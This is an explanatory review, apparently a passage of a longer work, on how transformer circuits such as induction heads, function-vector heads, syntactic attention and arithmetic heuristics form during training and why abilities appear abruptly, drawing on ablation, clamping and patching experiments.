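This experiment matches the mixed case, in which supplying one missing part makes an ability appear earlier. It suggests that having to connect two heads across layers normally delays the ability. But the change could also help other mechanisms that use the preceding token, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of induction heads.

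Ablation is more specific. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning, from the start of the window until the end of training. In small models with MLPs, removing them also reduced it, but the effect is harder to interpret because the MLPs may depend on the heads' output. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their large models, and they graded their evidence accordingly:

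| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, from correlation and mechanism |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, from correlation |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" uses only about 15 snapshots of each large model, so changes that happened at different times could appear simultaneous. It also suggests that the changes might occur when a model first learns to pass information between heads in different layers, which would allow many kinds of circuit, including induction heads, to form at once.

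Some direct evidence suggests that induction heads in large models do more than copy. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one induction head also handled lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. On tasks of this type, the head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct category, compared with about 25% if its attention were spread evenly across the four categories. But Olsson and colleagues chose these examples by hand, and an attention pattern does not show how much the head contributes to the answer.

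The results for the small models without MLPs favour the new-mechanism account. The induction heads began to contribute to in-context learning at the start of the window, so the little that existed earlier apparently had another source. However, parts of the circuit may already have been growing but were too weak for an ablation to detect.

### Why does the circuit form so suddenly?

Singh and colleagues studied how these parts develop in two-layer transformers without MLPs. Each training sequence showed two images of handwritten characters, each with a label, and then repeated one of the characters, whose label the model had to give. The labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so the model could not solve the task by memorising labels.

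At first, the model guessed between the two labels it had just seen and was right half the time. Then the loss dropped suddenly, accuracy rose to 99.99%, and heads in the second layer became induction heads.

The second layer had eight heads with overlapping functions. The model reached about 98% accuracy when the researchers kept only the strongest head in that layer, and about the same when they switched off only that head. Ablating the heads one at a time would therefore have suggested that none of them mattered much.

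The researchers also trained models with only one working head in the second layer. Every such model learned the task, though usually later, and its loss still dropped suddenly. So in this task, the sudden drop does not come from adding up the contributions of many heads.

To find its cause, Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping, in which they made some parts of the circuit work from the first step of training and let the model learn the rest. This is a stronger test than comparing checkpoints because it changes how the circuit develops. In the table, "marking" means steps 1 and 2, "matching" means finding the right position, and "copying" means passing the label to the output.

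| Parts supplied from the start | Parts left to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| None | Marking, matching and copying | After a plateau, over about 200,000 iterations |
| Marking | Matching and copying | Much more sharply, over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | Marking and matching | After a short plateau, over about 50,000 iterations |
| Marking and matching | Copying | Smoothly from the beginning |
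| Marking and copying | Matching | Almost smoothly |

The model learned copying or matching without a clear jump when the rest of the circuit already worked. The jump appeared when it had to learn several parts together. Singh and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which the output is a product of three quantities. If each quantity is a single number and the correct product is 1, training changes a at a rate proportional to

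bc(1 − abc)

When all three numbers are 0.1, a grows at a rate of about 0.01. If b and c are already 1, the rate is 0.9, or 90 times as fast. So all three grow slowly for a long time, then speed up together.

In the clamping experiments, each part developed smoothly only when the researchers supplied the other parts, so this smooth growth may not support the strengthening account. In ordinary training, all three parts could stay very weak for most of the plateau and grow mainly around the onset. The circuit would then be built at the onset, as the new-mechanism account predicts, although its parts would already exist in weak form.

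By the same arithmetic, ablation can miss parts that are already present before the onset. When each part is at 10% of its full strength, the product is only 0.1% of its full value, so removing a part would change almost nothing. A probe or a direct measurement of the weights might still detect the parts.

Changing the data can also delay one part of the circuit without affecting another. Adding more kinds of character slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while adding more labels slowed copying but not matching. Both changes postponed the sudden drop, so its timing depends on whichever part is slower to learn. These experiments used very small models and an artificial task, and the clamping involved only one induction head, so larger models may build the circuit differently.

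### Heads that change their function

In-context learning usually means few-shot learning, in which a prompt contains several examples of a task and the model completes another. Olsson and colleagues used a different measure. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that the two measures depend on different heads.

The heads important for few-shot learning produced function vectors, which are compact representations of tasks, such as naming a country's capital. If a researcher extracts a function vector from a few attention heads and adds it to the model's activations, the model will perform the task without useful examples.

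Yin and Steinhardt found these heads with a form of activation patching. They recorded each head's average output on prompts with correct examples, inserted it into prompts with shuffled answers, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. This causal score is better evidence of a head's function than its attention pattern is.

"Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?" compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The strongest heads of each type were mostly different, but a head that scored high on one measure tended to score fairly high on the other. Removing the top induction heads could therefore also remove some function-vector heads.

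To separate the two effects, Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads, and then did the reverse. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating the induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy no more than ablating random heads did, while ablating the function-vector heads reduced it substantially. In the smallest model, ablating either kind of head had a similar effect.

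On the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, however, removing induction heads had a greater effect than removing function-vector heads in most of the larger models. The gap narrowed as model size increased. The original finding is therefore better supported for the use of long contexts in general than for few-shot tasks.

Induction heads also remain important for some tasks in trained models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on artificial token sequences whose structure they had to learn from the context. Removing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance and severely impaired a model with 3 billion. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. But if some of the induction heads also produced function vectors, losing those vectors could have caused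 part of the damage.

Yin and Steinhardt then traced induction heads and function-vector heads through eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models. Induction scores rose sharply at about step 1,000 of 143,000, then levelled off or fell slightly. Function-vector scores began to rise only at about step 16,000 and grew gradually until the end of training. Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the time the induction heads appeared.

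The function-vector heads therefore matter most in the larger trained models but appeared too late to explain the initial rise in few-shot accuracy. Ablating a finished model shows what it relies on at the end of training, which may differ from what first produced the ability. Induction heads are the more likely cause of the early rise, but Yin and Steinhardt report ablations only for finished models, so this inference is based on timing.

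Many heads that ended up producing function vectors had first scored high as induction heads. Their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the opposite direction. They suggest two possible explanations:

- Induction is a simpler early version of the function-vector mechanism, and training gradually replaces it in some heads. This explains the one-way change, but some function-vector heads never had high induction scores.
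- These heads combine induction with another function, and their induction scores fall as their attention spreads to more kinds of token. This explains why the two scores go together, but removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still does considerable damage.

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) compared the two kinds of head in one trained model, GPT-J, and concluded that induction heads contribute to function vectors but are not their only source. The heads with the strongest effects attended mainly to the answers in the examples, as an induction head might. But some heads with fairly strong effects did not show the usual induction pattern on repeated random tokens.

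Conversion best describes the scores, but there is no causal evidence that the induction stage was necessary. To test this, researchers would have to block induction during training and see whether function-vector heads still formed. The later growth in these heads' scores was gradual and continued for most of training, which fits the strengthening account. However, with only eight checkpoints, a fast change in a single head could look gradual.

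*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes another group, symbolic induction heads, that help with relations between items in a prompt. Their outputs also work as function vectors, so one head can fit several definitions, and its label can change without a new circuit forming.

### One ability, two circuits

A single task can also depend on mechanisms that develop at different times, as in the small transformers that Daniels and colleagues trained to resume interrupted number sequences. The researchers looked for separate circuits that predict the first and second items after a label by removing as many connections as they could while keeping the error low. Of the 32,936 connections, 200 were enough to predict the first item with an error of 0.01, but their error on the second item was 0.64. A different set of 40 connections had an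 error of 0.02 on the second item and 0.32 on the first.

The model learned to use the label for the first item without being able to use it for the next one. In one test, every sequence in the context reached the same value at the point where one of them resumed, so that value gave no clue about which sequence it was, although the label still did. The model predicted the shared value correctly but failed on the item after it.

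Daniels and colleagues extracted the circuits only from late checkpoints, and from an earlier training run than the one that produced their main results. They therefore have causal evidence that the trained model contains two mechanisms, but only timing evidence that the label circuit formed at the onset.

Checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 provide a less artificial example. The model saw two English-to-Spanish translations, with the uninformative labels "X:" and "Y:", and had to translate another text. Its accuracy on the first token of the answer rose abruptly at about step 50,000, while its accuracy on the second token was higher and improved more gradually. When the researchers changed the labels to "English:" and "Spanish:", the gap disappeared.

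The model could therefore already begin a translation before the onset, but it could not work out from the examples that it should translate. On a benchmark, translation would seem to appear suddenly, although much of the mechanism must already have been there. This test measured only outputs, with 100 samples per checkpoint, so it cannot show whether the missing ability required a new head.

### Grammar after syntactic attention

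Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, looked for a similar connection between attention and grammar in BERT. BERT is a masked language model, which learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. If "nests" is hidden in "builds ugly nests", both other words help to predict it, because "builds" takes it as an object and "ugly" describes it. In a trained BERT, some heads specialise in such relations, so one might connect verbs with their objects and another adjectives with nouns.

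The researchers measured this syntactic attention by taking the best head for each grammatical relation and checking how often the strongest attention link from a word led to the word it depends on. They tested grammatical ability with BLiMP, which checks whether the model gives the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one.

Syntactic attention rose abruptly as the loss began to fall steeply. It then levelled off while the loss kept falling, and accuracy on the BLiMP grammar benchmark began to rise sharply. The steep fall in the loss took 20,000 to 30,000 training steps and came at a consistent point across three seeds. The attention score counts only the strongest link, so it could make a gradual shift look abrupt, but Chen and colleagues report that the transitions also appear with continuous metrics.

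The order of events suggests that heads acquire syntactic attention first and that grammatical ability depends on it. There is a reason for doubt, though, because across different seeds the models with more syntactic attention did not have better abilities. Chen and colleagues therefore intervened during training. They added a term to the loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (attention between grammatically related words)

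When λ is positive, training penalises syntactic attention. When it is negative, training rewards it. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three seeds were:

| Treatment of syntactic attention | Ordinary loss | BLiMP accuracy | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.77 | 74% | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 0.59 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 0.69 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 0.74 |

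Chen and colleagues trained each model further on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. With the penalty in place throughout, neither syntactic attention nor BLiMP accuracy had a clear onset. The researchers conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for complex grammar.

The intervention is good evidence that syntactic attention contributes to grammatical ability, but calling it "necessary" for the overall score is too strong. Guessing would give 50% on BLiMP, so a model that scores 67% still has considerable grammatical knowledge. Chen and colleagues say that the model eventually develops other ways to represent some of it. The penalty also discourages attention to many of the most useful words in a sentence, and it worsened the loss and the GLUE score. Some of the fall in BLiMP accuracy could reflect this wider damage.

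Rewarding syntactic attention did not raise the final BLiMP score. In those models, grammatical ability began to improve before syntactic attention had levelled off, so a moderate amount of syntactic attention may be enough. That could also explain why the amount did not predict grammatical ability across seeds.

Suppressing syntactic attention also caused an earlier drop in the loss, at about step 6,000, which suggests that the model had found a different strategy. If the researchers lifted the penalty before this drop, syntactic attention appeared sooner and more strongly than usual, and the model ended up slightly better, although the advantage disappeared with longer training. If they lifted it much later, the usual sharp rise in syntactic attention never happened. Lifting it during the drop gave the worst results.

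Two strategies seem to compete early in training, and the heads that form depend partly on what the model has already learned. This suggests that training builds specialised heads around the onset, and makes it unlikely that syntactic attention simply grows from fixed parts until it becomes visible. But Chen and colleagues tracked the best head for each relation and did not test whether the same head had contributed weakly beforehand. Their intervention also ran throughout training, so it could have affected many other parts of the model. Inserting a later checkpoint's attention patterns into an earlier one would test more directly what those patterns contribute.

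## Can a model gain an ability early if it is given its later attention patterns?

A model can gain a few simple abilities early if it is given its later attention patterns. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) took language models from shortly before an ability appeared and gave some of their attention heads the patterns those heads had shortly after. This recovered most of the improvement without further training.

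The result suggests that the earlier models lacked the right attention patterns but could already do much of the rest of the computation. It does not show whether the attention patterns appear all at once. In very small models, where researchers can follow training almost step by step, the right pattern begins to form well before the ability appears.

### Four tasks and their onsets

Baherwani and colleagues used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. Each task was a single prompt with one correct next token.

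| Task | Prompt | Correct next token |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | A string of numbers, then the same string without its last number | The missing number |
| In-context repetition | A text that contains "atten-" followed by "tion", and ends with "atten-" | "tion" |
| Pattern completion | An unfinished numbered list | The token that continues the list |
| Indirect object identification | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" | "Mary" |

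The first two tasks resemble the repeated sequences that induction heads continue. The third comes from Michaud and colleagues' search for quanta.

The researchers defined the onset as the first checkpoint at which the model ranks the correct token above all others. They assumed that once a model gets the answer right, it will keep getting it right, and their results confirmed this. They could therefore find the onset by binary search, which takes about eight tests for a run of 154 checkpoints.

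In one model with 410 million parameters, the probability of the correct number in the copying task stayed near 0 for most of training, then jumped to about 0.6 between two consecutive checkpoints. Probability is a continuous metric, so strict scoring did not cause this jump, although a plot of log-probabilities might show earlier gains.

All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned to copy, but some of the smaller ones never did. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* also found that training can succeed with some seeds and fail with others. According to *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a post about the same experiments, models of the same size reached similar training losses even when their abilities differed greatly. It would therefore have been impossible to tell from the average loss which of them had learned to copy.

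### Moving attention weights between checkpoints

If S is the table of a head's attention weights and V contains the vectors it reads at each position, the head's output is the product SV. Baherwani and colleagues replaced S and left V alone:

1. Run the prompt through the later checkpoint, the first one that answers correctly, and record the attention weights S′ of one head.
2. Run the same prompt through the checkpoint before it. At the same head, replace S with S′.
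3. Compute S′V with the earlier checkpoint's own V, and let the remaining layers run as usual.
4. Record how much the probability of the correct token rises, then repeat the process for every other head.
5. Select the 16 heads with the largest effects and replace their patterns together.

For example, if the earlier head spreads its attention evenly over 20 tokens, each gets 5%. If the later head puts 90% on the token that holds the answer, the patched head weights the information from that token 18 times as heavily. But the earlier checkpoint still determines what this information is and how later layers use it.

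Replacing the patterns of the top heads recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints, and replacing those of more heads raised the probability further. In the copying task, replacing the patterns of two heads produced most of the gain. Before the onset, both heads spread their attention almost evenly. Afterwards, one attended to the previous token and the other to the token the model had to copy.

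### What the earlier model could already do

A new attention pattern changes which tokens a head reads, but not whether the head can copy them. Since the later patterns helped the earlier checkpoint, some of its heads must already have passed on a token's identity in a form that made the model more likely to predict that token.

When the researchers replaced the heads' attention patterns one at a time, the previous-token head's pattern had one of the two largest effects on copying. Every later head still computed its own attention with the earlier checkpoint's weights, but the probability of the right answer rose anyway, so some later part of the model could probably already use information about the preceding token.

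This resembles the mixed case, in which one new part completes a mechanism that mostly exists. Inserting the attention patterns of a small group of heads produced most of the ability, which fits the new-mechanism account. But the model could already copy content before the onset, as the strengthening account would predict. The experiment does not show how long copying had worked, because it moved the patterns back by only one checkpoint, usually 1,000 training steps. Inserting them into checkpoints from 5,000 or 20,000 steps before the onset would show when the rest of the mechanism began to work.

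The patch also comes close to supplying the answer in the copying task, because the answer is already in the prompt and the patched attention pattern points to it. The earlier checkpoint only has to predict the token it attends to. If the answer were not in the prompt, the checkpoint would have more left to compute, even with the right attention pattern.

A head computes its attention from vectors that all the earlier layers have shaped, so the recorded pattern S′ also includes the effect of any change in those layers. The new pattern could come from changes in the head's own weights, in its inputs, or in both.

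### A head that attended to the wrong name

Baherwani and colleagues show one head from indirect object identification. Before the onset, its attention from the last position already gave considerable weight to "John". Afterwards, most of the weight was on "Mary". The change corrected an existing pattern rather than focusing diffuse attention.

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied a similar correction in Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. They compared each model's logits (the raw scores it converts into probabilities) for the two names. Early in training, the models preferred the right name about half the time, the chance level. They then got worse before improving until they were nearly always right. At its worst, after 2,000 steps, the 160-million-parameter model was right on only 32% of the prompts, although its loss on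 ordinary text was still falling. Nine more training runs at that size also fell below chance.

Dahiya and Blondin trace this to two computations that develop at different times. Early in training, some heads copy the repeated name, "John", to the output. When they replaced those heads' outputs with averages from prompts in which no name was repeated, the model's preference shifted towards "Mary". Another head lowers the logit of "John" in the trained model, but at the low point it gave the repeated mention less than 1% of its attention and had almost no direct effect on that logit. Both the attention and the effect increased as the model's choices improved.

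The researchers then moved this suppressing head's final weights into the checkpoint from the low point. Across the three models, this change alone recovered 35–68% of the total improvement in the logit difference between the names by the end of training. In one respect, this is a harder test than replacing an attention pattern, because the transplanted head has to compute its own attention from the early model's vectors. The early model must already have contained much of what the head needed, in a form similar enough to the final model's for the head to use.

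A separate experiment supports this interpretation. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the model's vectors at the second "John" with random ones. At the low point, this raised the 160-million-parameter model's average logit difference from −0.75 to +0.17, so the model now favoured "Mary". In the fully trained model, the same intervention lowered the difference from +3.79 to −0.34. The information at the second "John" therefore worked against the right answer early in training and supported it later. But because the intervention replaced the whole vector, the experiment does not show which information changed its role.

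When this ability appears also depends on how researchers define success. At the low point, "John" ranked about 15th in the model's vocabulary on average and "Mary" about 29th. Baherwani and colleagues require "Mary" to rank first, and report that models of about 124 million parameters often lack the ability by this standard. A model can therefore have a working mechanism for choosing between the names and still fail this test.

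### How much do the chosen heads explain?

When Baherwani and colleagues ranked heads by their effect, many of the top heads were attention sinks, which put most of their attention weight on the first token regardless of the prompt. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) describes a similar problem. If at least 70% of a model's heads mainly attend to the first token, ranking heads by their strongest pattern puts the sinks ahead of the heads that perform the task.

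Baherwani and colleagues therefore excluded every head whose attention to the first token had increased at all positions between the two checkpoints. This makes the remaining heads easier to interpret, but judging by their figures, only about 120 to 270 of the 384 heads remained in models with 410 million parameters. Some of the excluded heads had raised the probability of the right answer, perhaps because a head that turns into a sink stops adding irrelevant information. Part of the improvement at the onset may therefore come from heads that stop adding such information.

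The researchers also checked whether the same heads matter for different prompts. They ran the copying task with several strings on seven of the 410-million-parameter models and compared the top 16 heads for each pair of strings. On average, the two lists shared about 6 heads, an overlap of 0.229 (the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads in both lists). Random selection would give 0.048, or between one and two shared heads.

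Seeds differed widely around this average. One model had 10 heads in common and another had only 2, barely more than chance. Most models seem to have a core of heads that copy any string, but more than half of the heads on a typical list depend on the particular prompt. The onset also came at different steps for different strings. Baherwani and colleagues speculate that a model may learn how to copy before it learns when to copy. If so, the mechanism would already exist by the time of the later onsets.

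The researchers chose the heads for their effect on a prompt and then measured their joint effect on the same prompt, so some rise in probability was almost inevitable. They do not describe a comparison with randomly chosen heads. Dahiya and Blondin avoided the problem for their copying heads by selecting them on one set of prompts and testing them on another.

The four tasks are also simple, and the largest model has well under a billion parameters. Baherwani and colleagues say they don't know whether their results hold for more sophisticated abilities or larger models. Dahiya and Blondin extend the evidence to 1 billion parameters, but only on the task of choosing between two names.

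### Why is the right pattern hard to find?

Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues also designed a task that has one. A one-layer transformer sees 16 random bits and has to produce 16 new ones. Each new bit is 1 if an odd number of three particular input bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The model has to learn from examples which three inputs matter for each output. These are set by a fixed table, called a linear map, with one row for each output.

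Once a head attends equally to the right three bits, the model can easily compute the answer from their average. Averages of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 correspond to answers of 0, 1, 0 and 1. But attending to only two of the three bits doesn't help, because the third is equally likely to make the total odd or even. The model therefore gains almost nothing from learning a partly correct pattern.

In the experiments, rows with very few or very many relevant positions were the easiest to learn, and those with about half were the hardest. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* compares learning to a search in which the right row is harder to find when there are more possible rows. There are 560 ways to choose 3 positions out of 16, and 12,870 ways to choose 8.

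The length of the input also seems to matter, because the number of possible rows can't fully explain the results. There are 496 ways to choose 2 positions out of 32, fewer than the 560 ways to choose 3 out of 16. Yet with 32 bits, the models learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps unless each output depended on a single input bit or on all of them.

With 16 bits and three relevant inputs, the loss fell in jumps, and each jump came from learning one row. In one case, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, two heads went from nearly uniform attention to the right pattern for a single row. Runs with different seeds learned the rows in different orders and at different times.

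To test whether attention caused the delay, the researchers raised the heads' attention scores at the correct positions throughout training. The models then learned almost immediately. When each output depended on 8 of the 16 inputs, the model with raised scores learned the task in under 1,000 steps, while the ordinary model made almost no progress in 10,000.

The same happened in a second task, where each cell in a row of coloured cells depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. The model also has to work out from the context which of many rules applies. Longer rows lengthened the initial plateau, and with 512 cells the models made no progress in 10,000 steps. Raising the attention scores at the right cells cut the plateau to about 100 steps at every row length. Adding more rules mostly did not change the plateau's length, so the difficulty of working out the rule probably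 did not cause the plateau.

Further evidence comes from MLP-Mixer, which combines positions through a learned network instead of attention. It learned the linear map about ten times as fast as a transformer, but did worse on the coloured cells, possibly because it has to learn the same local pattern separately at each position.

The linear map probably exaggerates how abruptly models learn from ordinary text, where a partly correct attention pattern often helps a little. Attending to even one relevant word makes the next word easier to predict.

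### Does attention improve during the plateau?

In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) measured attention while the loss was still flat. In their main task, a transformer is given a list of 16 numbers. The model must copy the first number and then add each neighbouring pair, subtracting 17 whenever the sum is 17 or more. For a list that begins 3, 5, 16, the answers begin 3, 8, 4. To get the third answer, the model has to attend to 5 and 16.

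The share of attention that went to the correct positions rose gradually from near 0 to about 0.8. Much of the early rise came between steps 50 and 150, when the loss was hardly changing. At that stage, attention to the correct positions was still too weak for the model to add the pairs correctly.

This favours the strengthening account, because the right pattern was already growing before the onset. Checkpoints could easily miss such growth. It took about 100 steps in this small model, while most Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so a head that developed as quickly in Pythia could look uniform at one checkpoint and fully formed at the next.

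The model could also do parts of its tasks during the plateau, such as copying the first number of the list. When another task required it to rearrange a list in a specified order, it at first produced the right numbers in the wrong order. It had learned to copy numbers before it learned which positions to copy them from, and the Pythia experiments suggest the same sequence. In *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024) saw a comparable change when they trained BERT to fill in the missing entries of a matrix. At first the model only copied its input. When the loss suddenly dropped, it began to predict the missing entries, and its attention heads had changed to patterns relevant to the task.

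To find out whether slow attention learning caused the plateau, Gopalani and Hu intervened in the training of the model that adds neighbouring numbers.

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiply attention to the correct positions by 10 | The model learns faster |
| Multiply it by 0.2 or 0.5 | The plateau lasts much longer |
| Supply the final attention weights and embeddings from a trained model | No significant plateau |
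| Supply the final MLP | A plateau remains |
| Supply the final embeddings | A plateau remains |

Embeddings are the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer. The head needs them to compute the right pattern, but supplying them alone did not remove the plateau, so the attention weights must have made the difference. With the attention weights supplied, the model still had to learn its MLP and output layer from random weights, but it did so quickly. The delay in this task therefore came mainly from how slowly the model learned attention.

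*Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) reports a related result for modular addition. Guiding a network towards a trained teacher's attention pattern sped up learning nearly as much as guiding it towards the ideal pattern. The study explains the plateau differently. Once the MLP has memorised the training examples, the error is so small that attention receives almost no signal to change. Memorisation can't explain the plateaus Gopalani and Hu observed, because they trained on new examples at every step.

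Gopalani and Hu also looked at larger models, but only for two side effects of the plateau. During the plateau, their small models kept repeating the same token, and the models' vectors at different positions became nearly parallel. Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters showed both effects very early in training. In OLMo-2, with 7 billion parameters, the average similarity between vectors fell from 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 by step 600. This state ended too early to explain why the same model's accuracy on the first token of a translation stayed low until about step 50,000.

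### How slow growth turns into a jump

Gopalani and Hu do not explain why attention learns so slowly. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, offer an answer based on a simplified model that receives T random vectors, each with d entries, and has to apply a fixed but unknown transformation to the last one. The model must learn both which vector to read and how to transform it.

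At first, the output weights are zero and the model spreads its attention evenly, so the last vector gets only 1/T of it. While the output weights are zero, changing the attention doesn't change the output, so attention can't improve yet. The output weights can improve, but only slowly, because the vector they need is mixed with all the others. As they improve, attending to the last vector begins to reduce the error. More attention to that vector then gives the output weights a clearer signal, which improves them further and in turn strengthens the signal for attention.

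Let w be the progress of the output weights and a the lead of the last vector's attention score over the others. Near the start of training,

dw/dt = λ(1 + a) and da/dt = λw, where λ = 1/(T√d)

Both quantities start at zero, so w = sinh(λt) and a = cosh(λt) − 1. For small t, these are approximately λt and (λt)²/2, so attention lags behind the output weights. When λt is 0.1, w is about 0.1 and a is about 0.005. When λt is 1, they are about 1.18 and 0.54. Both grow smoothly and at an increasing rate.

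From these equations, Zucchet and colleagues estimate how long the loss takes to fall by a fraction ε:

(T√d/2) × ln(2εT√d)

The length of the plateau is roughly proportional to T√d, so doubling the number of vectors, T, roughly doubles it. In simulations, the length grew as T^0.99 and d^0.49, close to the predicted exponents of 1 and 0.5. When the relevant vector occurred B times, it received B times as much attention at the start, and the plateau was shorter by almost exactly a factor of B. This is good evidence that weak initial attention causes the delay in this model.

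A further effect makes the change in attention look more sudden than it is. A head converts its raw scores into attention weights with a formula called softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. With 512 tokens, of which one is relevant and the others have equal scores, the relevant token's share depends on its lead as follows:

| Lead in raw score | Share of attention |
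|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 3.8% |
| 6 | 44% |
| 9 | 94% |

The score rises by the same amount in each step, but the share rises by less than 4 points in the first step and by about 40 in the second. A head with a lead of 3 would look almost uniform on a plot, even though it was already a third of the way to a lead of 9. Baherwani and colleagues compared attention weights, so some of the patterns that looked new may have been growing in the raw scores for some time. Gopalani and Hu found that plateaus lasted longer with softmax but also occurred without it, so softmax isn't the only cause of abrupt learning.

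*Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* supports the idea that attention has to learn after the output layer. In its main task, a one-layer transformer learns to detect whether a sequence contains a particular symbol. If training starts with one update to uniform attention and only then moves to the output layer, the model provably fails for at least one choice of symbol.

This order seems to conflict with the interventions of Gopalani and Hu. If output weights drive attention learning, supplying finished ones should shorten the plateau, but a finished MLP made little difference, possibly because they never supplied all the later parts together. The model with the finished MLP still had to learn the matrices that determine what the head copies, which are close to the output weights in Zucchet and colleagues' model.

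Zucchet and colleagues found similar behaviour in a more realistic task. The model sees a list of paired tokens, then the first token of one pair, and has to recall the second. Transformers usually solve this with an induction circuit, which needs a sparse attention pattern in each of two layers. Both patterns formed at the same time, and performance jumped only once. The time before the jump grew with the number of pairs to the power 2.25, much faster than the simplified model predicts for a single pattern. The researchers suggest that the two patterns slow each other down, much as the parts of the induction circuit did in Singh and colleagues' experiments.

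*Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) reports that some effects appear only when researchers analyse several heads together, so a model with one head would not capture them. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) calculates which attention pattern the training data favour most, and finds that this pattern changes from uniform attention to copying in a phase transition as the amount of data grows. Training may not reach the favoured pattern, so the result does not rule out gradual growth in an actual run.

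Zucchet and colleagues do not claim that sparse attention explains every emergent ability. Most published examples come from comparing models trained with different amounts of computation, so the cause could be longer training, greater size or both. Networks made only of MLPs, which have no attention, can also learn abruptly. So when a model has to do a harder calculation after finding the relevant tokens, attention may not be what it lacks.

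## What changes inside a model when it begins to do arithmetic or answer multiple-choice questions?

Many of the best-known emergence curves come from arithmetic and multiple-choice exams, but the two abilities look quite different inside a model. In the models researchers have examined internally, arithmetic depends on thousands of small contributions that build up gradually during training. To answer a multiple-choice question, a model also has to link its chosen answer to a letter. A few attention heads do most of this linking, and one model learned it over a fairly short part of training. The studies of arithmetic circuits start after the ability has appeared, and the evidence on when models begin linking answers to letters comes only from their outputs, so neither establishes how the ability first develops inside the model.

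### Which parts of a model do the arithmetic?

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied sums that a model answers without writing out intermediate steps. They used four models with 6 to 70 billion parameters, and only numbers that each model's tokenizer treats as a single token.

To locate the circuit, the researchers ran a model on a problem such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced the output of one attention head or MLP with its output on an unrelated problem, such as "21 + 17 =". They then measured how far the model's probabilities shifted from the first answer, 158, towards the second, 38. They repeated this for every head and MLP at every position, using 100 correctly answered problems for each of the four basic operations.

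Very few attention heads mattered, and each copied information about one number or the operator to the final "=" sign. The MLPs had a much larger effect. In Llama 3 8B, a probe could read the answer at the "=" sign only from about the middle layer onwards. The circuit contains only MLPs in those layers, so these MLPs must produce the answer. When the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with average values, the circuit still accounted for 96% of the model's performance.

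An MLP consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the incoming vector and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the strength of its response, to the residual stream. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for each arithmetic operation. Roughly 45% of the neurons important for one operation were not important for the others.

### How small rules produce the answer 158

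Many of these neurons follow simple rules, which Nikankin and colleagues call heuristics. One neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a property of only one of the two numbers, such as whether it is even, and often supply information that later layers use. The researchers matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one kind of rule.

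Several rules together can single out 158, though no one rule can do so alone. The table combines the rule from layer 24 with two invented ones and gives each number one point for every rule it fits.

| Rule | 148 | 157 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The result is between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The result is between 140 and 160 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The result ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
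| Total | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

If any rule is missing, another number ties with 158. A real model has many overlapping rules, so losing one does less damage. When the researchers disabled all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on the sums that fit the rule fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Disabling neurons from several rules that fit a particular sum did much more damage than disabling the same number of neurons whose rules did not fit it.

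A mechanism like this can make an ability appear suddenly without any new part. Suppose the model also always adds 3 points to a common number such as 100, and that each rule in the table starts at 0 points and slowly strengthens. The model answers 100 while each rule contributes less than 1 point, and 158 once each contributes more. An exact-match score for this sum would jump from 0 to 1, even though the rules had strengthened gradually.

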